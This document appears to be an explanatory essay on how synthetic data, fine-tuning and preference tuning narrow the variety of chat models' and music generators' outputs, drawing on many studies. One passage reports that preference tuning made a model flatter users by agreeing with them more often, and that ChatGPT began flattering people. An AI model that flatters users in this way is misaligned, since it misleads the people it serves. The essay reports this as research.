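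Rare styles can disappear even if nobody prefers one style to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process, called model collapse, and credits Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 study of models trained on earlier models' output. Suppose an average of one in every thousand songs a model writes is in an unusual style, and the next model trains on 1,000 of that model's songs. There is a 37% chance that none of them is in that style. The next model then has no examples of the style to learn from, and if every later model trains only on its predecessor's songs, the style is unlikely to return.

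The more dramatic predictions of model collapse often depend on replacing all human data with AI-made data in every round of training, which *Position* (2026) calls unrealistic. The usual remedy is to keep training on human data too. *Position* argues that the loss of rare examples still matters for languages and dialects with little written material, because AI-made data can more easily overwhelm a small amount of real data.

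Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that filtering AI-made data for quality can make variety fall faster. This happens when the filter compares each example with a narrow reference collection and removes the unusual ones. A music company that filtered generated songs by their resemblance to its own past hits would run this risk. In their experiments, combining references from several organisations reduced the loss of variety without requiring anyone to share the original data.

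## Chat models tuned on preferences

The formula for preference tuning predicts that a style preferred by a modest majority can take over a model's output. But the formula describes tuning that runs to completion, and chat models also go through other kinds of training that can reduce variety. To separate these effects, researchers need copies of a model from before and after each stage. Most companies release only the finished model, if they release anything, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models along with the training data.

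### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all built from one base model. Three belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Each line has one version for each stage of tuning: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and a final stage that rewards correct answers on tasks a program can check, such as maths and programming.

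The developers fine-tuned the Think line on about 2.3 million answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They made the Instruct line by training the fine-tuned Think model on a further 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. They made the remaining six versions, called RL-Zero, by training the base model directly on the checkable tasks.

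The 15 tasks included news summaries, school maths, programming, questions about contested values and story writing. Each task had 164 to 817 requests, and each model answered every request 16 times. The table shows how much the average distance between those answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Checkable tasks | Variety left at the end |
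|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety before any training on preference data. The Instruct line's loss at fine-tuning looks smaller, but that line began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the number of different sources behind the examples matters, and they advise developers who value variety not to rely on one or two teacher models. They also note that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a model that had already narrowed.

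Preference tuning removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct line. The effect may have been smaller in the Think line because little variety was left by that stage. The developers never tuned the base model directly on preferences, so the comparison can't show how much variety preference tuning would remove if it came first.

The effect of preference tuning also depended heavily on the task. In the Instruct line, it removed 53% of the base model's variety on one set of news summaries and 63% on predicting a program's output. On school maths it restored 21%, but the later training on checkable tasks removed 37%.

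The RL-Zero models kept their variety but solved only between 50% and 61% of the school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. Their training put little pressure on them to change their answers to most other kinds of request, because it used checkable tasks, which did not reward anything like a good story.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 57% to 64% remained on maths and 83% on instructions with exact rules about format. The researchers also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. This made the answers worse on most tasks but hardly more varied, so writing out the reasoning doesn't cause the narrowing.

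### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

Stories have no correct answer, so a developer can't excuse a loss of variety in them by saying the model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues used 500 story prompts and calculated the Vendi score, the effective number of different outputs, for each set of 16 stories. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as a judge to compare each version's stories with the base model's.

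| Version | Effective number of stories out of 16 | Comparisons won against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 3.2 | 93% |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 2.8 | 97% |
| Instruct, finished | 2.6 | 97% |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 2.9 | 97% |
| Think, after preference tuning | 2.6 | 98% |
| Think, finished | 2.6 | 97% |

Fine-tuning accounted for more than four-fifths of the loss of variety in both lines and for nearly all the gain in quality. Preference tuning reduced variety a little further, and the models tuned this way won a few more comparisons.

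The win rates may be inflated. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the Instruct line's training examples, so a judge from the same family might favour a style like its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Think line learned from other companies' models and won just as often. But an AI judge may favour AI prose in general, and no human readers took part. The base model is also easy to beat because it has not been trained to follow requests. Some of the variety in its 6.9 effective stories probably comes from ignoring the prompt.

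Even if human readers agreed with the judge, the method would miss repetition across stories. The judge compares one story from each version at a time, so it can't mark a model down for having written nearly the same story before. A person who asks for a single story is probably better off with the tuned model, but an editor who asks it for 16 gets the equivalent of fewer than three distinct stories.

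Karouzos and colleagues also used a program that judges whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. The program compares stories sentence by sentence, matching them by position, which is a crude way to compare plots. Scores above 1 mean that the texts contradict each other more than they agree. The base model's stories scored 1.16, the finished Think model's 1.12 and the finished Instruct model's 1.02. So the tuned models' stories still described different events, even though they had become much closer in overall meaning. Adorno described hit songs in a similar way, as fixed types with changeable details.

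The loss was sharper on questions about values. One task came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries discussed contested subjects with chat models and rated the replies. The effective number of answers fell from 4.6 in the base model to 1.6 in both finished lines. The contradiction score fell to 0.95 in the Instruct line, which suggests that its answers had begun to take the same side as well as use the same ideas. The Think line's score stayed at 1.04, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether its answers expressed different positions or were just inconsistent.

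*Narrowing the Horizon* proposes a way to find out which ideas disappear after tuning. The researchers asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, wording the question 64 ways and collecting 50 answers to each version. They sorted the answers into 48 topics and estimated which became more or less common after tuning. They report that a model specialised in climate questions kept a broader range of solutions, which suggests that what a model is trained to do can matter as much as how strongly developers tune it.

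### Whose preferences Olmo 3 learned

Olmo 3's preference data contain little evidence of what people like. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the roughly 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, Olmo 3's developers paired an answer from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, with one from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny one, and labelled the larger model's answer as better without asking anyone to compare the two. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the last 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

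The developers looked for pairs of answers with a clear gap in quality because of a problem in an earlier attempt. *Olmo 3* (2025), their own report, describes how they improved the models that wrote the answers and found that tuning worked no better than before. They think both answers in each pair had become too good, so the model learned nothing useful from the contrast between them.

A model learns competence more than taste from a pair like that. Popularity matters most when people favour one of two about equally good answers, and a developer who wants large gaps in quality will tend to leave those pairs out. The Olmo 3 results therefore show what happens when a model is trained to imitate stronger models and score well with an AI judge. Learning from human popularity could narrow a model more or less than that, and these results don't test it.

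The preference pairs introduced other habits too. Before the developers filtered the data, about a fifth of the preferred answers were over 500 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* also found that the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after preference tuning. The increase was larger when researchers used only the pairs of strong and weak answers than when they used only the GPT-judged pairs. A model can evidently learn to flatter from pairs that no user rated, though OpenAI had partly blamed thumbs-up clicks when ChatGPT began to flatter people.

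Earlier research had attributed more of the loss of variety to reward models. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that tuning with a reward model reduced variety both among answers to one request and across different requests. The second effect means that a model can carry the same habits from one subject to another. The Olmo 3 results are compatible with this, since preference tuning did reduce variety in the Instruct line, but they place much of the cause a stage earlier, in the example answers a model learns to imitate.

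### Why different companies' models agree

Jiang and colleagues found that answers from 25 models closely resembled one another. This counts against preference tuning as the main cause, because each company hires its own raters, so tuning should lead their models to different favourites. Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a short description of a range of slim phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both answered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

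Agreement between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models is harder to explain than agreement between two models from one company, which might well share data. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause because companies don't publish their training details. They suggest that companies may train on similar data, or that one model's output may have ended up in another's training data.

Olmo 3 is a clear example of the latter. Its Instruct model learned from DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT models through the example answers, and from Qwen and GPT models again through the preference pairs. A model trained this way is almost bound to sound like its competitors. Something similar happened to American pop in the years after the CD was introduced. De Laat found that a small group of specialist producers supplied most of the innovation in that period, while the music became less diverse. Listeners had many performers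 to choose from, but the same few producers often made their records.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how Jiang and colleagues measured the agreement. They asked each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time and eleven other subjects, 50 times per subject. They had another model list the images in the 750 metaphors about time.

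| Image of time | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, offered several metaphors to choose from. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant image and many rare ones. They found the same pattern in answers from 43 openly available models, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them. In that set, 90.2% of the answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

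This corrects the description, but the answers were still highly uniform. Of the 617 that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. The effective number of images was 1.86, which is less variety than two equally common images would give. Time was also the least varied of the twelve subjects on the measure that Jiang and colleagues used for repetition within a model.

The more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged, but checked that threshold only against answers to unrelated requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Such answers can be similar in other ways. For example, "time is a river" and "time is a candle" share a subject, a form and three of their four words. The original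 pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains to be explained. Neither study collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much of that convergence is peculiar to AI.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the wording of a request reliably made the answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues had instead tried choosing words in a way that gives unlikely ones more of a chance, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. They concluded that companies should also change how they train models. But if the models already contain unusual images, users can get some of them just by asking.

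### What the base model already favours

Fortier and colleagues look for the cause earlier still, in the base model. After each stage of tuning, they ranked 100 open-ended requests by how uniform the answers were. The rankings barely changed from stage to stage, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99, though later stages made answers slightly more alike overall.

They then tested base models without any tuning. They gave each model the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and let it finish the sentence. The answers were varied and sometimes odd, comparing time to a rubber band or a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening, the answers converged.

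| Base model, with the friendly opening | Time | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | river, 87% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 | thief, 85% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 | thief, 76% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Four cheerful words had much of the effect that people usually attribute to tuning. They probably make the rest of the text look like a helpful assistant's reply, and the models had learned a narrow range of ways to continue such a reply. Three companies' base models used the same image for doubt and for language, which suggests that some of the agreement between finished chat models comes from their shared training text. The models' images for hope differed, but all three involve light.

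Fine-tuning amplified the image that was already most common. When Fortier and colleagues added a single example with a subject's most common image to the training data, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the subject. When they added one with the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. A developer who adds popular examples to a training set may therefore make popular images far more frequent in the answers than expected, while a few unusual examples have almost no effect.

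The experiments cover only metaphors about five subjects, and the fine-tuning used one 8-billion-parameter model and about a thousand examples, far fewer than the millions that companies use. The team did not examine the original training text, and a preliminary check found that an image's frequency there could not by itself predict which image would win. Base models may also have been trained on a good deal of chatbot writing from the web. Fortier and colleagues suspect this of Qwen3, which converged more readily than the others. If so, some of what looks like a natural tendency in base models may come from earlier models' tuning.

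The Olmo 3 results also seem to conflict with the idea that fine-tuning can only reveal what was already there. Broader examples restored much of the variety that two teachers had removed from the Instruct line. Most likely, the original training makes some answers much easier for a model to produce than others, and the fine-tuning examples then determine how closely it keeps to them. Preference tuning adds a further push, which was small for stories and large for summaries. None of these experiments shows how large the push would be if the preferences came from a broad public.

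### Asking for something else

If a model can still give unusual answers, a company might reasonably give it a bland default and let people ask for what they want. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether asking still works after one-sided tuning. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side and checked progress during training.

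As intended, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training. But they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. The decline was steeper with longer training and with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested value.

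When the researchers trained the models only to recognise which answer matched which value, the models regained much of the lost ability, and their default mostly stayed the same. So a company could keep a narrow default and still have a model capable of other answers, but it would have to train for this deliberately.

Dierking and colleagues chose an extreme case, in which training favoured one side of a single value, and don't present it as a picture of commercial chat models. Schaeffer and colleagues had success with rewording requests, which suggests that present models still respond to instructions. But a person who has never heard of dub won't ask a model for it, and radio listeners in Frith's account depended on stations to play them things they hadn't thought of.

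### A reward model for each country

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each country instead of pooling everyone's preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using the PRISM ratings from each country. It leaves out the United States and Britain, whose opinions it treats as the majority's.

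They start with a general reward model trained on broad preference data, then look for the choices that set a country apart. If Mexican raters preferred an answer that the general model also scored higher, they discard the pair because it adds little information about Mexico. This removes half to two-thirds of the data. They then give less weight to pairs where the general model strongly favors the answer the raters rejected. In the basic version of the formula, if the general model gives the Mexican choice a 40% chance of winning, the pair gets a weight of 0.67 (40 divided by 60). A 10% chance gives a weight of 0.11.

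They tested each reward model on conversations it had not trained on, measuring how often it gave a higher score to the answer a country's raters had chosen than to the one they had rejected. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward model | Mexico | South Africa | Average of seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, unchanged | 51.6% | 64.1% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary training on the country's ratings | 60.9% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
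| Training only on distinctive pairs | 52.9% | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| Distinctive pairs with weights | 67.7% | 60.4% | 62.7% |
| The same, with adjusted settings | 63.4% | 64.2% | 63.4% |

The unchanged general model was barely better than guessing for Mexico, so pooled preferences fit some countries worse than others. Training on each country's own ratings produced most of the improvement, and the new method added 1.3 points on average. The method also needs only a third to a half of the data. Its weights are essential, because a model trained only on a country's distinctive choices lost what the country shares with others and did worse than guessing.

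Oh and colleagues also tested the models on a subset of comparisons meant to isolate each country's distinctive preferences. The final method agreed with the country's raters on only 28.7% of these, hardly more than the 27.4% from ordinary training. They don't aim for a high score here, since a model that scores well may have become biased. This is a sensible precaution, because a choice that strongly conflicts with the general model may be a mistake or an endorsement of something harmful. But it may also be what makes a country's taste different, and the formula doesn't distinguish among the three.

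The method therefore makes each national model only modestly different from the general one. It also pools opinion within each country, so a Chilean with unusual tastes doesn't benefit unless other Chileans share them. The scores cover only the reward models. A chat model tuned strongly on any of them could still produce a narrower range of responses, because a separate reward model for each country changes which style is favored there, but not how strongly tuning favors it over others.

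### Matching the whole spread of answers

A developer can instead train one model to give different answers in the same proportions as people do. Skobelev and colleagues did this successfully on surveys, and Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, examined how such training affects a model's other abilities. Jo used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already tuned.

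One dataset contained 1,506 survey questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. One was about how much priority the government should give to increased spending on education. Of those who answered, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not top, 8.2% a lower priority and 3.9% something that should not be done. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model a single right answer. Jo trained it to give each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. On questions the model had not seen, the distance its answers would have to move along the scale of options to match the public's fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after. Just making the model more random, by the single amount that worked best across all questions, reduced the distance only to 0.17.

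Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used 8,714 questions from the television game *Family Feud*, in which a panel of 100 people might be asked to name something people read besides books. The distance here runs from 0, when the model gives each answer as often as the panel does, to 1, when they have no answers in common. On new questions, training reduced it by about 0.07, to 0.67, which is still far from the panel's answers. The model gave none of the panel's answers on about 30% of questions before training and about 20% afterwards.

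The model also lost its ability to write creatively after training on *Family Feud*. Jo concludes that the effects on unrelated tasks are unpredictable. A larger model might have done better, but the result is a reason to doubt that training on lists of short popular answers would restore variety in songs or stories.

Dierking and colleagues propose combining such a target with ordinary preference tuning. The developer decides how often each point of view should appear, for example in half the answers individualist and in half collectivist. An AI judge identifies the view in each answer, and training raises the reward while keeping the shares close to the target. In their experiments, this improved the reward on one value while moving the balance of views on another towards its target.

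The method leaves the developer to choose which views to include and what share each gets. It also controls only the balance between views. Dierking and colleagues show that, within each view, their method's best solution has the same distribution of answers as ordinary tuning, so the individualist half could still be made up of nearly identical answers. Frith noticed the same weakness in radio quotas for national music, which often resulted in local variants of one global style.

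## Music generators tuned on ratings

Music generators are the AI systems closest to Frith's subject, because they turn a written request, and sometimes lyrics, into recorded music. Developers tune some of them on preferences, much as they tune chat models, but seldom on preferences taken directly from the public. More often, they train the generator to score well with a program that predicts how a panel of hired listeners would rate a recording. The generator therefore learns the panel's taste, which may differ from the market's.

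### Learning from the best and worst version

In *DiffRhythm+*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that generates full-length songs from lyrics and a style description. They collected 300,000 hours of music from the internet and filtered it down to about 120,000. Chinese songs, English songs and instrumentals were in a ratio of 2:2:1. After the first round of training, two automatic judges helped pick the best 25,000 hours for fine-tuning. The judges' ratings therefore influenced the model's training examples before any preference tuning began.

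For preference tuning, the model produces several versions, and the judges score them. The researchers pair the best version with the worst and keep the pair only if the scores differ by more than 0.4 on a five-point scale and the winner scores above 3. The model then trains directly on these pairs, with the usual penalty for moving too far from its starting point. One judge, SongEval, scores songs with vocals but can't score instrumentals, so Audiobox Aesthetics, a program from Meta, scores those.

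Chen and colleagues scored 200 songs from each stage of training. The share that scored at least 3 was 44% after initial training, 59.5% after fine-tuning and 81.5% after preference tuning. When preference tuning used real recordings as the winners instead of the model's own best versions, the share reached only 64.5%. If the judges that picked the winners also gave these scores, as seems likely, part of the gain shows only that the model had learned what those judges reward.

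Thirty people also rated the songs, and DiffRhythm+ did better than the model it replaced. But the two models had different training data and designs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The researchers measured how good the songs sounded and how closely the songs as a group resembled real music, but not how much they differed from one another.

### Who supplied the ratings

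In *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 2,399 songs from 16 people with musical training. Four of them rated each song, and they received $5 a song. They scored how well a song held together, how memorable it was, how natural the singer's breathing and phrasing sounded, how clear its structure was, and how musical it was overall. The researchers say they wanted the consensus of expert musicians, not personal taste.

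Nearly all the songs came from AI systems. ChatGPT wrote lyrics and style descriptions, and five generators turned them into recordings. These were the commercial services Suno, Udio and Mureka, along with YuE and DiffRhythm. DiffRhythm, the predecessor of DiffRhythm+, contributed the most songs. The judge that helped tune DiffRhythm+ had therefore learned to rate songs largely from examples by DiffRhythm and its competitors. Six people worked on both SongEval and DiffRhythm+.

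Audiobox Aesthetics draws on a larger panel. According to *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025), 158 raters from an outside company scored recordings from 1 to 10 on four scales, including enjoyment. To qualify, their scores had to agree closely with experts' scores on technical quality and complexity. The paper says the raters represent the opinions of the general public, but *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) describes them as people with audio-related backgrounds. In *SMART* (2025), Jonason, Casini and Sturm point out that Meta has not disclosed the raters' cultural background or musical training.

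Other judge models are trained on SongEval's ratings too. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) gave competitors SongEval's data to train on. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) also trains a judge on it, but adds 1,569 mostly human-made Chinese songs rated by four experts. Developers who choose different judges may therefore still tune their generators to the taste of the same 16 people.

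In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew on a wider group to train a reward model. Most of its roughly 17,500 human comparisons came from paid crowdworkers, and the rest came from SongEval's musicians and visitors to Music Arena, a public site for comparing music generators. Two of the researchers also listened to 30 pairs of clips that visitors had voted on. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs, but one agreed with the public vote on only 19 and the other on 21. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that people who work on music together agree with each other more than with the public.

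Expert ratings are closer to the standards of craft by which Frith thought listeners should judge pop than to a popularity count. A record company's talent scouts probably applied similar standards. The panel has more power than the scouts did in one respect. Rival scouts could back different records, but once developers average the panel's ratings, no single rater can back a song that the others dislike.

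### Trophies from the public

Google DeepMind collected the public's preferences for *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with MusicLM, a model that generates music from a description, which Google had put on a public website. Each request produced two 20-second clips, and the user could award a trophy to one of them. The site gave no instructions on how to choose, because the researchers wanted people's overall taste. They kept only choices by people who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

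A reward model trained on these choices picked the winner of a new pair 60% of the time. The research team tried the same task on 156 pairs and also matched the users 60% of the time. For written summaries, Cideron and colleagues cite agreement of 73% to 77%. A predictor can do no better than always choosing the majority's favorite, so if 60% is the highest accuracy possible, listeners split about 60 to 40 on the average pair. Strong tuning could then make nearly all of the generator's music the kind that this modest majority prefers.

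Raters with years of experience of varied music preferred the tuned model's clip to the original's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. A second version, tuned on measures of sound quality and of how well the music matched the request, won 83%, and a version tuned on both kinds of reward won 87%. Each comparison involved only two clips, so the test couldn't measure how similar a tuned model's clips were to one another.

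Users seem to have cared little whether a clip matched their request. The reward model was about as accurate when the researchers hid the request from it. The clip that matched the request better won only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with better sound quality won 53.3%. When the researchers tuned the generator too far, its music matched requests much less well. Tuning on these ratings could therefore narrow what listeners hear in a way that the simple two-style arithmetic leaves out. Someone who asks for an unusual style might get something pleasant in a more common one, and might even pick it as the winner.

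### The style a reward favours

*MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used automatic scores instead of human choices, which are hard to collect in large numbers. The researchers generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 requests and scored them for match with the request, technical quality and "semantic consistency". To measure semantic consistency, they trained a program on the same licensed instrumental music as the generator and had it sort moments of sound into 1,024 types. A clip's score is the average logarithm of the program's confidence in the best-fitting type for each moment. The score is high when every moment clearly belongs to a type that was common enough in the training music to form a group, so in practice it rewards familiar sounds. Silence and noise also scored well, so the researchers had to set an upper limit.

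A winning version had to beat the loser on all three scores. So an unusual clip with excellent sound could not beat a more typical one, even if listeners would have preferred the unusual clip. The slight unusualness that helped hit songs on the chart would count against a clip here.

Ziv and colleagues counted a steadier tempo as an improvement. They estimated the speed of each clip in successive 3.33-second windows and calculated how much it varied. For the larger of their two models, tuning cut the variation from 8.01 to 6.11 beats per minute. This is a sensible measure for a generator that loses the beat by accident, but it would also penalise a pianist who slows down for expression or a song that changes speed for its last chorus.

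In a human study, listeners tended to prefer the tuned version of the larger model to the original. Its win rate was 17 percentage points higher than its loss rate, with a margin of error of 10 points. But the clips as a group moved further from a reference collection of real music, with a standard measure of that distance rising from 4.96 to 11.26. The rise could mean that the clips had become more alike, or only that they had become cleaner than ordinary recordings.

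Meta's enjoyment score has a taste of its own. Jonason and colleagues used it to score ten-second excerpts of real piano recordings.

| Recording | Predicted enjoyment (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Chopin waltz, played by Ashkenazy | 7.60 |
| Oscar Peterson, "Someone to Watch Over Me" | 7.48 |
| Ludovico Einaudi, "Nuvole Bianche" | 7.41 |
| Conlon Nancarrow, a study for player piano | 6.40 |
| John Cage, a sonata for prepared piano | 5.96 |
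| Silence | 3.24 |

Many listeners would agree with this order, and that is a problem for anyone who loves Cage. After the researchers tuned a small piano model on the rating score, its pieces had more notes and almost no pauses.

The reward model from Kim and colleagues also scores some kinds of music higher than others. On a collection of professionally catalogued tracks, average scores for different tags spanned about 2 points, with happy, folk and jazz near the top and industrial and experimental near the bottom. At a 2-point gap, the model predicts that listeners will choose the higher-scoring track about 88% of the time. Tracks in major keys scored above those in minor keys, and guitars, pianos and violins scored above drums and synthesisers.

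Popular tracks scored higher too, although the model had no play counts. The researchers scored 106,401 freely licensed recordings and sorted them by number of listens. The average score rose from −1.41 in the least played tenth to 0.08 in the most played. With that gap, the popular track would be expected to be preferred about 82% of the time. The overall correlation between score and listens was weak, at 0.285, and popular tracks may have better recordings. Still, a developer who tunes on such a score would partly favour popular music without using a popularity count.

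Preference tuning can target accuracy instead of taste. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hallucination-Free Music*, used it to make a song generator sing the lyrics it received. They transcribed the generated songs, counted the wrong sounds and preferred the songs with fewer errors. Their best method reduced the error rate by 7.4%. This rule still affects the music, because it counts more than five extra speech sounds in one place as an error and so might penalize an ad-lib such as "baby, baby" between two lines.

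### When picking favourites increased variety

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, selecting music by preference score did not narrow it, contrary to expectation. They gave 100 instrumental requests to four generators, made up to 32 versions for each request and kept the one with the highest score. They then compared the average distance between the 100 winners with the average distance when each request had only one version.

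| Generator | Score, one version | Score, best of 32 | Match with request, one version → best of 32 | Change in variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | −0.75 | 1.21 | 0.139 → 0.204 | +66% |
| AudioLDM2-music | −0.82 | 0.43 | 0.264 → 0.297 | +39% |
| MusicGen-medium | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0.380 → 0.404 | within 10% |
| MusicGen-large | 0.39 | 1.37 | 0.386 → 0.392 | within 10% |

The scores had to rise, because the researchers used the same score to choose the winners and to grade them. This selection did not guarantee more variety, which increased only for the two generators whose ordinary output scored badly. Their winners also matched the requests better. A likely explanation is that a weak generator produces similar, muddled music for different requests. If selection finds the versions that follow the request, the results for a jazz request and a techno request will sound less alike. The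 MusicGen models already followed requests fairly well, so they had less room to improve.

The 100 winners came from 100 different requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person who made the same request many times would hear more variety or less. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among responses to the same prompt, asking chat models for 16 stories from each one.

Selection is also a weaker test than tuning, because it leaves the model unchanged. Choosing from 32 versions can't make any output more than 32 times as likely as before. Suppose 1% of a generator's output is in a style that always gets the highest score. Picking the best of 32 raises that style's share to at most 28%, because the rest of the time none of the 32 versions is in that style. If 80% of raters preferred the style, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise its share from 1% to more than 99.9%. Selection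 can still suppress a style that always scores badly, because the 32 versions will nearly always include a better-scoring one. But the next request draws on the model's full range again, while tuning changes the model for every later request.

Kim and colleagues also tried something between selection and tuning. They left each model unchanged but adjusted the random noise it starts a piece from so that the music scored higher. As with selection, the weaker generator benefited more. Music from TangoFlux, which scored badly to begin with, moved closer to a reference collection of real music, while music from a small version of Stable Audio Open, which scored better at the start, moved further away.

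### When tuning went wrong

Tuning the model itself produced less encouraging results. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had a small generator make 900 clips, kept the 90 highest-scoring ones and trained the generator on those alone. They repeated this twice, each time starting from the newly trained model.

| | Average score | Requests on which it beat the original, out of 100 | Distance from real music |
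|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.26 | | 1.76 |
| After one round | −0.10 | 67 | 2.05 |
| After two rounds | −0.22 | 48 | 2.59 |
| After three rounds | −0.43 | 41 | 2.74 |

The formula from Ferbach and colleagues predicts that when people repeatedly pick their favourites, the favoured style takes over and the average score keeps rising. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the score rose once, then fell below its starting point. The formula assumes that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, but a real model trained on 90 clips copies them imperfectly, and the next round selects from those copies. Kim and colleagues think that each round also drew on a narrower model, but they didn't measure variety directly. They suggest adding outside recordings to the training set, which is also the usual remedy for model collapse.

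The clearest sign of lost variety comes from Jonason and colleagues' piano model. After 200 rounds of training with a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model, the number of notes in a piece clustered around 70, but the pieces covered a wider range of pitches and had more contrast between loud and soft. Fourteen listeners from a computer science department rated them 1.2 points higher out of 10 than the original model's pieces.

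The researchers then ran 1,000 rounds without the penalty. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. When they overlaid 1,000 pieces, distinct patterns appeared, showing that many pieces had the same notes at the same moments. They judged this from pictures of the combined notes, so there is no figure to compare with the chat models' loss of variety. But the penalty seems to have mattered here much as it did for Chan and colleagues' music recommender.

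### Music the models never heard

Some kinds of music are scarce in AI research datasets even before tuning begins. In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) examined 152 papers that introduced such datasets, covering more than a million hours of music. Only 14.6% of the hours were music from the Global South, which they define as Africa, Latin America, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Oceania. African and Central Asian music each made up less than 1%.

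The training hours were also spread unevenly across genres. The table compares each main genre's share of those hours with its share of the recordings that Mehta and colleagues counted in MusicBrainz, an online music encyclopaedia.

| Genre | Share of training hours | Share of MusicBrainz recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Pop | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| Rock | 17.0% | 33.6% |
| Classical | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Electronic | 12.8% | 6.7% |
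| Country | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| Hip-hop | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Folk | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Experimental | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Pop is the largest genre in the training data, but its share is slightly smaller than in the encyclopaedia. Classical and country music have much larger shares than they do there, while rock, hip-hop and folk have smaller ones. Popularity alone can't explain this pattern. Researchers may have used whatever data they could obtain, and they have long favoured classical music as a subject. Mehta and colleagues also examined 244 papers on generating music, and 94 of them dealt with classical music.

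These gaps affect how generated music sounds. Mehta and colleagues warn that an imitation of an Indian raga can sound like a Western pop melody on a sitar. They also say Suno may round the microtones of Arabic maqam music to the nearest Western note. About half of the papers they surveyed are about generating written notes rather than sound, and written notes often leave out such details.

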